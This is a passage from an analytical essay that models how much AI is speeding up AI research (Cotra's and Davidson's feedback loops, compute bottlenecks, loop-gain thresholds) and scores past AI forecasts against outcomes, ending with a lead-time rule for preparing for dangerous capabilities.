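In Cotra's calculation, better research speeds up algorithmic progress but not the growth of training compute. If algorithms normally provide half the growth in effective compute, they have to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. If they provide two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because METR's estimate is uncertain.

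Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are about equally important:

pace of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. If tripling research effort every year was just enough to keep algorithms improving at a steady rate, sustaining twice that rate would require effort to grow ninefold a year. If experiment compute still only triples, labour has to grow 27-fold a year, since √(27 × 3) = 9. No company can hire that fast, so AI would have to provide an ever larger multiple of the human work. Because Anthropic has already kept up the faster pace for months, Cotra raises her estimate to about 10, though she calls it very uncertain.

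A tenfold gain in this sense means every researcher does everything ten times faster, which is worth much more than a team ten times as large. Cotra finds her figure surprisingly close to the 12-fold gain reported in Anthropic's informal staff polls.

Other reasonable assumptions give much lower numbers. Kwa cites a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that weights labour at 0.55 and compute at 0.45. Kwa applies it directly to overall progress, without Cotra's step for training compute, and finds that doubling the pace takes 3.5 times as much labour. METR also attributes only about 80% of the acceleration to AI, so AI's own contribution is about 1.7-fold rather than twofold. The table leaves out the extra labour needed because ideas get harder to find.

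| Speed-up from AI | Algorithms' share of normal growth | Weight of labour in research | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Half | 0.5 | 9 times |
| 2 times | Two-thirds | 0.5 | 6.3 times |
| 2 times | All | 0.55 | 3.5 times |
| 1.7 times | Half | 0.5 | 5.8 times |
| 1.7 times | 84% | 0.55 | 3.0 times |

The 84% in the last row is the share from the earlier calculation for Claude Opus 4.6. If algorithms have driven most recent progress, as Kaplan says, the lower rows are closer to the truth. That wouldn't be reassuring, because if a threefold gain in labour sped up progress this much, the next threefold gain could matter as much, and it is easier to reach than another tenfold gain.

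Cotra is more worried that the gains will compound, as better models speed up work on their successors. She writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lifland and colleagues also took METR's estimate as a reason to expect fully automated AI research much sooner, probably in 2027.

### Davidson's feedback loop

More capable AI could automate AI research soon without causing runaway progress afterwards. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the new evidence strongly supports early automation but only moderately supports an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating even without more chips.

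An intelligence explosion depends on a loop in which more capable models supply more research labour, the labour increases total research effort, and the effort produces more capable models. The loop accelerates only if each link is strong enough.

Davidson thinks the link between AI capability and research labour is much stronger than he used to believe, because a moderate rise in capability recently brought a large increase in labour. METR's small experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), supports him. Participants tried to make a training script run faster with help from a randomly assigned model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up from a model released only four months later. However, the task had a clear score, and AI is best at that kind of work.

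Davidson changed his view of how labour translates into research effort only a little. A near-doubling of progress from labour alone would rule out the view that compute already limits research so tightly that extra labour is almost useless. It wouldn't rule out a compute bottleneck that appears later, which he always considered more plausible. Progress could also slow when compute stops growing if some algorithms work only in larger training runs.

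Davidson thinks the link from research effort to capability is slightly stronger than he previously believed. Reinforcement learning made progress easier for a while, so the same effort produced more improvement. People who doubt that AI caused the recent speed-up should raise their estimate of the link's strength more than he does, since they need another explanation for the faster progress.

He thinks an intelligence explosion may or may not happen. Even without one, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, which he thinks society couldn't handle.

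### Can labour replace experiments?

The main objection to an intelligence explosion is that researchers need chips to run the experiments that show which ideas work. Beyond some point, additional automated researchers would just wait for the same chips. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most of the AI researchers interviewed named the time that experiments take to run as the main constraint. One of them already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute.

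Economists describe such limits with a formula in which a parameter *ρ* sets how well one input can replace another:

pace of progress = (½ × compute^*ρ* + ½ × labour^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

Compute and labour both start at 1. If *ρ* is 0, the formula reduces to Cotra's square root, and enough labour can make progress arbitrarily fast. If *ρ* is negative, progress has a top speed of 2^(−1/*ρ*) while compute stays fixed. The table shows that top speed and the labour needed to reach lower speeds.

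| *ρ* | Top speed | Labour for 2 times the pace | For 3 times | For 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 4 | 9 | 100 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times | 4.2 | 10 | 200 |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 4.5 | 12 | 810 |
| −0.4 | 5.7 times | 5.2 | 22 | Impossible |
| −1 | 2 times | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

The column for a doubled pace hardly varies for *ρ* between 0 and −0.4. We can therefore infer from Anthropic's recent progress that *ρ* is well above −1, but we learn almost nothing about whether progress could become 10 or 100 times faster. We would need to see a much larger speed-up to know which row is right.

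According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimates of *ρ*, which measures how easily labour can substitute for capital (here, compute), range from −1.2 to −0.15 in the wider economy. Epoch AI had used a figure of about −0.4 from US manufacturing to argue that any explosion would soon fizzle out. With *ρ* at −0.4, no amount of labour could make progress more than 5.7 times as fast. This conflicts with the median estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* that full automation would initially make software progress 8 times as fast.

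In the Forethought note, Davidson considers the economic estimates a poor guide to AI research because they come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by perhaps a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. A washing machine factory gains little from brilliant workers without more equipment, whereas a brilliant researcher can design a smaller experiment that answers the same question or stop a failing one early.

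Davidson also points out that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A skeptic could reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and those grow as the models do. Davidson answers that developers had enough compute for fewer and fewer such experiments over the previous ten years, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow.

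Anthropic's compute figures may further weaken the skeptic's reply. If most of its training runs stayed below 10^26 FLOP in 2026 while its chip supply kept growing, it could run more near-frontier experiments than before. This would help explain why its researchers haven't hit a bottleneck yet, but it would also mean that avoiding one depended partly on new chips.

Davidson's best guess is that *ρ* lies between −0.2 and 0, so bottlenecks would hardly matter early in an explosion and could stop it later. In 2025 he gave a 10–40% chance that effective compute would grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

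*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure how well labour can replace compute in AI research. It uses spending data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more compute per researcher, labour and compute are good substitutes.

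The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *ρ*), is the usual measure of how easily labour can replace compute. If it is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough for an explosion to be possible, but if it is below 1, compute eventually limits progress. Whitfill and Wu estimated 2.58 when they counted raw compute, and −0.10 when they counted how many near-frontier experiments the compute could run. A negative elasticity is impossible, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra labour would be useless without more experiments.

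The two results differ because each operation became cheaper while each frontier-sized experiment became more expensive. We can't tell from the data which way of counting is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Epoch AI has since estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and training compute for experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. If the ratio of research to training compute changed over the years, the estimate based on experiments could be badly wrong.

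A newer objection concerns the evidence from Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong reason to give them more compute. Allowing for this, he finds that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, rather than METR's figure of 80%.

Suppose that progress doubled while Anthropic's research compute rose to 2.5 times its old trend. With Greenblatt's weights, the extra compute would speed up progress by a factor of 2.5^0.45, or 1.5, so labour would have to account for only the remaining factor of 1.3. Davidson's argument against strong bottlenecks assumes that compute growth hasn't accelerated, so it would be much weaker. METR's confidence that training compute didn't cause the speed-up doesn't rule out this scenario, because experiment compute is a separate quantity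 and outsiders can't see the redacted evidence.

### What separates fizzling from takeoff

The number that decides whether progress fizzles or takes off is the combined strength of Davidson's loop. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate it by multiplying the strengths of the links:

loop gain = return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability per unit of algorithmic progress

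If developers stop adding chips and staff, progress still accelerates when the loop gain is above 1 but slows when it is below 1. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 2^(1 − loop gain) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months and that chips and staff stay fixed.

| Loop gain | 3 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings |
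|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14 months | 81 months | 34 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 40 months | 80 months |
| 1.2 | 10 months | 23 months | 29 months |

After three doublings the difference between fizzling and takeoff is only a few months, which would be easy to miss in real data.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the loop gain. They assumed that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, so the return to research is 1. They calculated from Epoch AI's data that a 2.7-fold increase in effective compute adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The loop gain then exceeds 1 if each additional point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

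Cunningham and colleagues estimated that researchers' productivity has actually risen by about 9% for each point of improvement in model scores. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when coding agents had no clear benefit. If the newest models make researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported in the spring, the gain is 9% a point, compounded over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the loop gain would be at most about 0.56.

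METR's experiment with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 suggests a somewhat higher figure of 12% per point. This assumes that the models are four months of progress apart, or about five points at the trend rate, and that the 1.8-fold gain compounds evenly over those points. The gap may well be larger than five points, which would lower the figure. The experiment also measured labour on only one well-suited task, and total research effort rises by less than labour does.

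The 15% threshold is no more certain than the 9% figure. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, which is near the low end of published estimates. If efficiency grows sixfold a year while research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 9%, and with tenfold growth it falls to 7%. In either case, the loop would already be at or above the critical point. But research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

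A loop gain below 1 can still make progress much faster. If the gain is 0.56, the improvement from new chips and staff makes the AI researchers better, and these researchers add 0.56 times as much improvement again. That added improvement leads to a further 0.56 times as much, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 times what the chips and staff would have achieved alone. Anthropic's doubled pace is therefore consistent with a loop that would die out if its supply of chips stopped growing.

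The slowdown model still works when the loop gain is below 1. All lasting growth then comes from adding chips and people, and AI multiplies the effect. If chips and people each grow half as fast, progress eventually slows by half too, as Whitfill and colleagues calculated, though the slowdown takes longer when the loop gain is close to 1. With a loop gain above 1, limits on chips no longer slow progress in proportion.

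Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar condition in a different way. He compares how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how much harder further progress becomes. If the ratio of the first to the second is above 1, small gains grow from one generation of models to the next. More money and chips can speed up progress without changing this ratio, so fast growth alone doesn't show that AI has entered a self-amplifying phase. A company could also enter that phase before anyone notices a change of pace.

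In Burtsev's model, companies can reach this point together even if none would alone. Suppose an improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 times as much further improvement there and 0.4 times as much at the other, through published ideas or staff who change jobs. Each company's own ratio is below 1, but the total is 1.1. Data from a single company could therefore make the industry look safer than it is.

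Acceleration could also be temporary, because easy gains run out and AI may speed up only some parts of the work. If software already runs at 50% of the best possible efficiency, AI can at most double its efficiency. In a note that METR (2026) published in July, Whitfill and Cunningham listed shortages of data and compute among the reasons acceleration might fade. They found none of the evidence overwhelming and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

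Training time limits how fast progress can accelerate, because a better algorithm helps with research only once a developer has built it into a working model. When Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added this delay to their model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, very fast takeoffs became less likely. In Burtsev's model, if each generation takes six months and the ratio is 1.5, an extra gain in capability can grow by at most half every six months, however many AI researchers are working.

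## Forecasts and how earlier ones turned out

The formal models allow anything from a slowdown to a takeoff, depending on numbers that nobody has measured well. The record of earlier forecasts gives a rough idea of how far off a prediction about AI is likely to be, and in which direction.

### Predictions that growth would slow

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued that training compute could not keep growing as fast as it had been. OpenAI had found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or grew more than 11-fold a year. If the price of compute stayed constant, a run on that trend would cost as much as a year of the Apollo program by October 2024 and more than US GDP by June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the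 second date would move only to May 2027. The supply of chips would also limit growth. By the end of 2025, training one model would require every AI chip in every data center for three years, and a tenfold error in the number of chips would shift that date by only a year.

An earlier forecast was that training compute would stop doubling every 3.4 months well before 2026, and it did. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* puts the doubling time since the start of deep learning at about six months. Grok 4, which had the largest known training run, used about a thousandth of the compute that the 3.4-month trend implies for July 2025.

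But the break slowed AI progress much less than Lohn and Musser expected. They thought that better algorithms probably wouldn't fully make up for slower compute growth, and that researchers would turn to more specialized applications. Instead, developers kept increasing compute four- to fivefold a year, and general models kept improving. Lohn and Musser also considered traffic between chips arguably the main obstacle to larger models, when a very large run used 4,480 chips. By 2024 the largest systems had about 100,000. Nesov's case for a slowdown after 2028 also starts from the cost of a training system, so it too could be right about compute but a poor guide to capability.

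In late 2024, news outlets reported that the largest new models were improving less than their developers had hoped, and many commentators said AI was hitting a wall. They were partly right, because pretraining was bringing OpenAI little improvement at the time. But reinforcement learning was already making up for this, and capability kept growing at the faster rate that had begun that year.

Some people made the argument again in August 2025, taking GPT-5 as proof that human-level AI wasn't imminent. *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* replied that one of them had offered no evidence beyond GPT-5 itself.

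### Forecasts of the time horizon

Ryan Greenblatt had thought that much larger reinforcement learning runs might bring an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. He therefore expected horizons to double about every 170 days for the next two years, and he cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%.

METR's later estimates of the doubling time mean that progress was at least one and a half times as fast as he expected, but the horizons themselves were closer to his forecast. GPT-5's horizon on METR's revised tasks was about 3.5 hours, and doubling that every 170 days gives about 24 hours by mid-November 2026. METR measured up to 27 hours that month, though on harder tasks.

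The same change of tasks makes it hard to score Cotra's forecast. On January 14, 2026, she gave a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she went a little higher because growth might have sped up. Seven weeks later, after METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she thought her forecast was much too low and guessed over 100 hours.

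METR's November measurement of 27 hours doesn't show which of her forecasts was better, although it is close to the first and the second was almost four times as high. She made both for tasks like those in METR's old suite, which can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR would have to test the same models on both the old and new tasks to compare the forecasts. Her second forecast also started from a very uncertain number. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow about eightfold between early February and the end of December. Starting from 12 hours, that gives 96 hours, but starting from 5.3 hours, the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6, it gives only 42.

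The 80% time horizon is easier to score because it is much shorter, so the old tasks could measure it for longer. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that most members of a forecasting panel expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026. It reached that length in April.

Unlike the people who expected progress to stall, *METR Time Horizons* accepted that growth had sped up, but it expected the faster pace to end soon. Its chart showed doubling times returning to seven months by the end of 2026. That hasn't happened, although the essay's wording, "2026 or 2027", allows another year. Even if growth had slowed promptly, the extra progress would have remained. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven makes time horizons about ten times longer, a gain that would take about two more years at the old rate.

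### Forecasts of test scores

Two sets of forecasts from early 2025 covered some of the same tests. One came from a survey, which Epoch AI scored in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* after the year ended. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made the other in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, after trying six statistical methods on past data.

Each forecasting method was fitted to the older models in a set of 38 and checked on the newer ones. The simplest methods predicted test scores directly from a model's release date or training compute. The others first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a test score. The table gives the typical error for the best models, in percentage points.

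| Starting from | Direct prediction | Through ratings by chatbot users | Through a combined benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasts based on release date were the most accurate, probably because the date reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. But some of the test periods were only two months long, so the errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be. Pimpale and colleagues based their own forecasts on release date and users' ratings, which were available for more models than the combined score.

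The next table compares both sets of forecasts with what happened. The survey's figures for SWE-bench Verified come from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026).

| Test | Survey median for end of 2025 | Statistical forecast for January 2026 | Actual score at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 87% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 62% | 66% | 82% |
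| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | – | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard math problems) | 40% | – | 40.7% |

These forecasts were good on the whole. They were too high for software repairs, too low for hacking and computer use, and almost exactly right for mathematics.

Forecasts for 2026 were much less accurate. In August 2025, Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026. He also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year before then.

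The largest forecasting error was in research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem of the caliber of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Their median answer was about 2054, but AI solved one of the seven in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he thought problems with known answers might be much easier for AI than original research.

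### How AI 2027 has held up

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, contains unusually many checkable predictions. In it, AI takes over all coding at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. This timeline was never the group's median estimate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo considered 2027 the single most likely year, but his median had already moved to 2028.

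In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised this to about 75% by July, as more data came in. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would already have given 75% in February. A month later they put the range at 70–90%.

Dividing the time between publication and a predicted event by the graded pace shows how long the event would take at that pace. The scenario ends 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the same point would come after 51 months, in mid-2029. At 75% it would come at the end of 2028, and at 90% in the spring of 2028.

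The average hides large differences:

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Largest AI company's annualized revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The most important prediction was how much AI would speed up AI research, because the rest of the scenario depends on it. In February the speed-up was behind schedule, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. With this better evidence about one company, the prediction went from the scenario's weakest to one of its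 strongest. The scenario's authors did this grading themselves, and the parts that matter most for catastrophic risk are still in the future.

### How fast errors grow with distance

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how reliably past trends predict future costs, using cost records for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. At each past date, they extended the trend of the previous five years to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting forecasts, more than 6,000 in all, with what happened.

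They treated progress as a steady trend plus random shocks whose effects persist. If *m* is the number of years of past data and *τ* the number of years ahead, the average squared error grows in proportion to

*τ* + *τ*²/*m*

The first term comes from accumulated shocks, and the second from error in measuring the trend. The second becomes larger than the first once a forecast covers a longer period than the data. AI's faster trend began in 2024, so for forecasts beyond about 2029 the biggest uncertainty is whether forecasters have measured the right trend.

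Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies are less predictable. The size of the yearly shocks was about three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale. Dividing one by the other converts an error in cost into an error in timing, which then comes out about the same for fast and slow technologies:

| Years ahead | Typical error relative to a one-year forecast | Typical error in timing |
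|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 2 | 1.5 times | 15 months |
| 5 | 2.9 times | 2.4 years |
| 10 | 5 times | 4.2 years |

The observed errors were about 1.4 times as large as this simple version predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in streaks. Todd's five-year forecast for FrontierMath came true more than three years early, which is a fairly ordinary error by that standard.

These figures probably make extrapolation look better than it is. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. None of the technologies they kept improved nearly as fast as METR's time horizon, which grows about tenfold a year. DNA sequencing improved fastest. Its cost fell by about 57% a year, so a dollar bought about 2.3 times as much sequencing each year.

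### Do the errors point one way?

Since 2024, most forecasts of AI capabilities have underestimated the pace of progress. Todd found that superforecasters (people with the best records in predicting world events) and the general public made this error, as did AI experts to a lesser extent. An analysis from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found the same error in forecasts of benchmark performance from an earlier tournament with cash prizes.

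Forecasters don't always underestimate AI, though. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisited a survey in which 352 AI scientists had predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Six years later, their overall expectations looked "just right". For technology in general, Farmer and Lafond found that progress over periods of more than 11 years was slightly slower than the trend predicted.

The leaders of AI companies have also been too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. AI has reached that level in mathematics, but the best models still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for an ordinary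 employee, so Anthropic's forecast was probably too early overall.

Recent errors don't show that every forecast should be pushed further toward faster progress, because most of them come from one event, the change of pace in 2024. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Dozens of forecasts that were too slow for this reason are evidence of only one surprise. Forecasters have since adopted the faster trend, and if growth slows now, they will overestimate progress.

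Todd's other mistake, which is easier to correct, was to treat equal steps in percentage scores as equal progress. Near the bottom of the scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big an improvement as going from 10% to about 20%, not to 12%. People who overlook this will keep underestimating how quickly low scores rise.

### What forecasters expect now

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates repeatedly, sometimes to later and sometimes to earlier. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. During 2026, the group moved the date earlier. The table shows the median forecasts of two group members for an "automated coder", a system so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers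 than stop using AI for coding.

| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Most of the change in April came from METR's data. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he reduced this to one year.

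In August Lifland and colleagues added a method that doesn't use time horizons. If AI now makes programmers *S* times as fast, and the excess over 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

time to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((*S*\* − 1)/(*S* − 1))

where *S*\* is the speed-up at which human programmers stop being worth keeping. Kokotajlo's estimates were a present speed-up of 2, a final one of 20 and a doubling time of five months. That requires 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. Reducing the doubling time to 3.6 months, which is what Anthropic's staff surveys suggest, gives November 2027.

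METR's assessment of Anthropic then implied that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. A speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group. Lifland and colleagues now think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress. They mean a system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028.

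They used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing experiments keeps improving at the recent rate | July to September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates keeps growing | Late 2027 |
| AI's help with software research keeps growing faster with each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| The speed-up that Anthropic's staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
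| The full model, keeping only the versions that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

If the group is wrong, the last date in its forecast will fail before the others. The whole forecast will look doubtful if models released in the first half of 2027 improve no faster than those of 2026, or if leading companies are still competing for human researchers at the end of 2027.

Other people revised their views after the same assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks many of the revisions respond to evidence that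 people should have taken seriously months earlier. He also warns against plans that work only if the decisive events come in 2027.

### The case for slower progress and slower effects

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) makes the most detailed case against these dates. He largely endorsed METR's findings at first but changed his mind within weeks. His first objection is that METR studied AI research at one company. Even if AI takes over that research, progress in other fields may depend on data that AI companies can't collect quickly. Evidence that coding and AI research are speeding up doesn't show whether those fields will speed up too.

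He also thinks that researchers exaggerate how much AI helps them. He calculates that if AI made each of Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep frontier models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. By Tadepalli's calculation, this implies that frontier models make them only about 1.3 times as fast. That speed-up is relative to GPT-5.2, not to working without AI, so the full effect of AI must be larger.

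With a present speed-up of 1.3 instead of 2, Kokotajlo's formula puts the automated coder in early 2029, just nine months later. The delay becomes much longer only if the speed-up also grows more slowly.

His third argument is that Google DeepMind caught up in 2026, although its reported gains from automated research look more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If automated research decided who leads, a company with less of it should have fallen further behind. He accepts that DeepMind may still trail in unreleased models. A steadily widening Anthropic lead through 2027 would be evidence against his argument, as would fast progress in fields where data are slow to collect.

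Other skeptics mostly accept that models will improve but expect the world to change slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a normal technology, like electricity, whose effects take decades because companies, professions and laws have to adapt to it. Patel gave a more technical reason in *Timelines June 2025* (2025). He argued that large companies have trouble getting humanlike work out of language models mainly because the models don't keep learning on the job, rather than because the companies are cautious or slow to change.

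So far the skeptics have been right about the economy as a whole. As most forecasters expected, AI has had no large effect on economic output or employment. But adoption has been a bit faster than expected. AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, while most of Todd's panel had forecast 4%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Evidence that would count against the skeptics' view includes a clear rise in productivity growth, large job losses across many occupations, or models that learn a job over months as a new employee does.

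Slow economic change is weak evidence about catastrophic risk. A hospital needs years to reorganize around AI, but someone who wants help with a biological weapon doesn't have to wait for an industry to adapt. AI developers can also adopt their own models much faster than other companies can.

### How many independent forecasts there are

Most of the forecasts for 2027 and 2028 rest on the same evidence, so their apparent agreement is only partly independent. Before November, nearly all the forecasters relied on METR's time horizons. The November revisions draw on METR's assessment of one company, whose most informative evidence outsiders can't see. The forecasters also influence one another. Cotra works at METR, Tadepalli and METR's Thomas Kwa both use Greenblatt's formula, and Kokotajlo chose a five-month doubling time partly because Greenblatt and Lifland thought the true doubling time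 was longer than the surveys implied.

Using several methods doesn't solve this. In August, Lifland and colleagues were encouraged that forecasts based on time horizons, coding speed-ups and revenue all gave similar dates for the automated coder. But all three measures grow partly because the same models are improving, so if that improvement slowed, all three forecasts would be wrong together.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared two ways of forecasting technology costs: extending the trend over time, and relating cost to total production so far. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods were wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts. The 2025 test forecasts show the same pattern. The survey and the statistical model were both six or seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 to 20 points too low on Cybench.

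The large surveys of AI researchers are more independent of METR, but they are slow to appear, and the December 2024 survey was badly wrong about mathematics. Much therefore depends on METR's assessment of Anthropic. If the true acceleration is at the low end of METR's range, the main reason for the earlier dates forecast in November largely disappears.

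## When preparation has to begin if the growth rate is uncertain

People can prepare for dangerous AI capabilities without deciding which of these forecasts is right, but they need to know whether they could still finish in time if the faster forecasts came true, and what they would lose by starting now if those forecasts turned out wrong.

### The lead-time rule

Lead time is the time between starting a preparation and having it in working order. Work has to begin that long before the danger arrives. Nobody knows that date, so planners need the probability that the danger arrives within the lead time. A simple rule is to start when

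*p* × loss > cost of starting now

Here *p* is that probability, and the loss is the harm from being unready. The cost is the extra cost of starting now rather than later, such as money spent on a measure that turns out to be unnecessary. If starting early costs a twentieth of the loss, a 5% chance is enough to justify it. If the preparation would prevent only half of the loss, the chance has to be at least 10%.

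A median date alone is a poor guide to this probability. The table compares two planners whose median estimate for the arrival of the danger is about six years from now. The confident planner sees a two-thirds chance that it arrives in 4.8 to 7.5 years, while the unsure planner's two-thirds range is 3 to 12 years.

| Lead time | Chance of arrival within it, confident planner | Unsure planner |
|---|---|---|
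| 1 year | Almost 0 | 0.5% |
| 3 years | 0.1% | 16% |
| 5 years | 21% | 40% |

With a 5% threshold and a lead time of three years, the confident planner can wait another 14 months, while the unsure planner should have started 13 months ago. When the median date is further off than the lead time, more uncertainty means an earlier start, although people often treat uncertainty about AI as a reason to wait.

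Real forecasts are closer to the unsure planner's. In Farmer and Lafond's records of past technologies, forecasts two years ahead were typically off by 15 months. If these errors follow a bell curve, a danger that forecasters expect in two years has about a one-in-three chance of arriving within 18 months.

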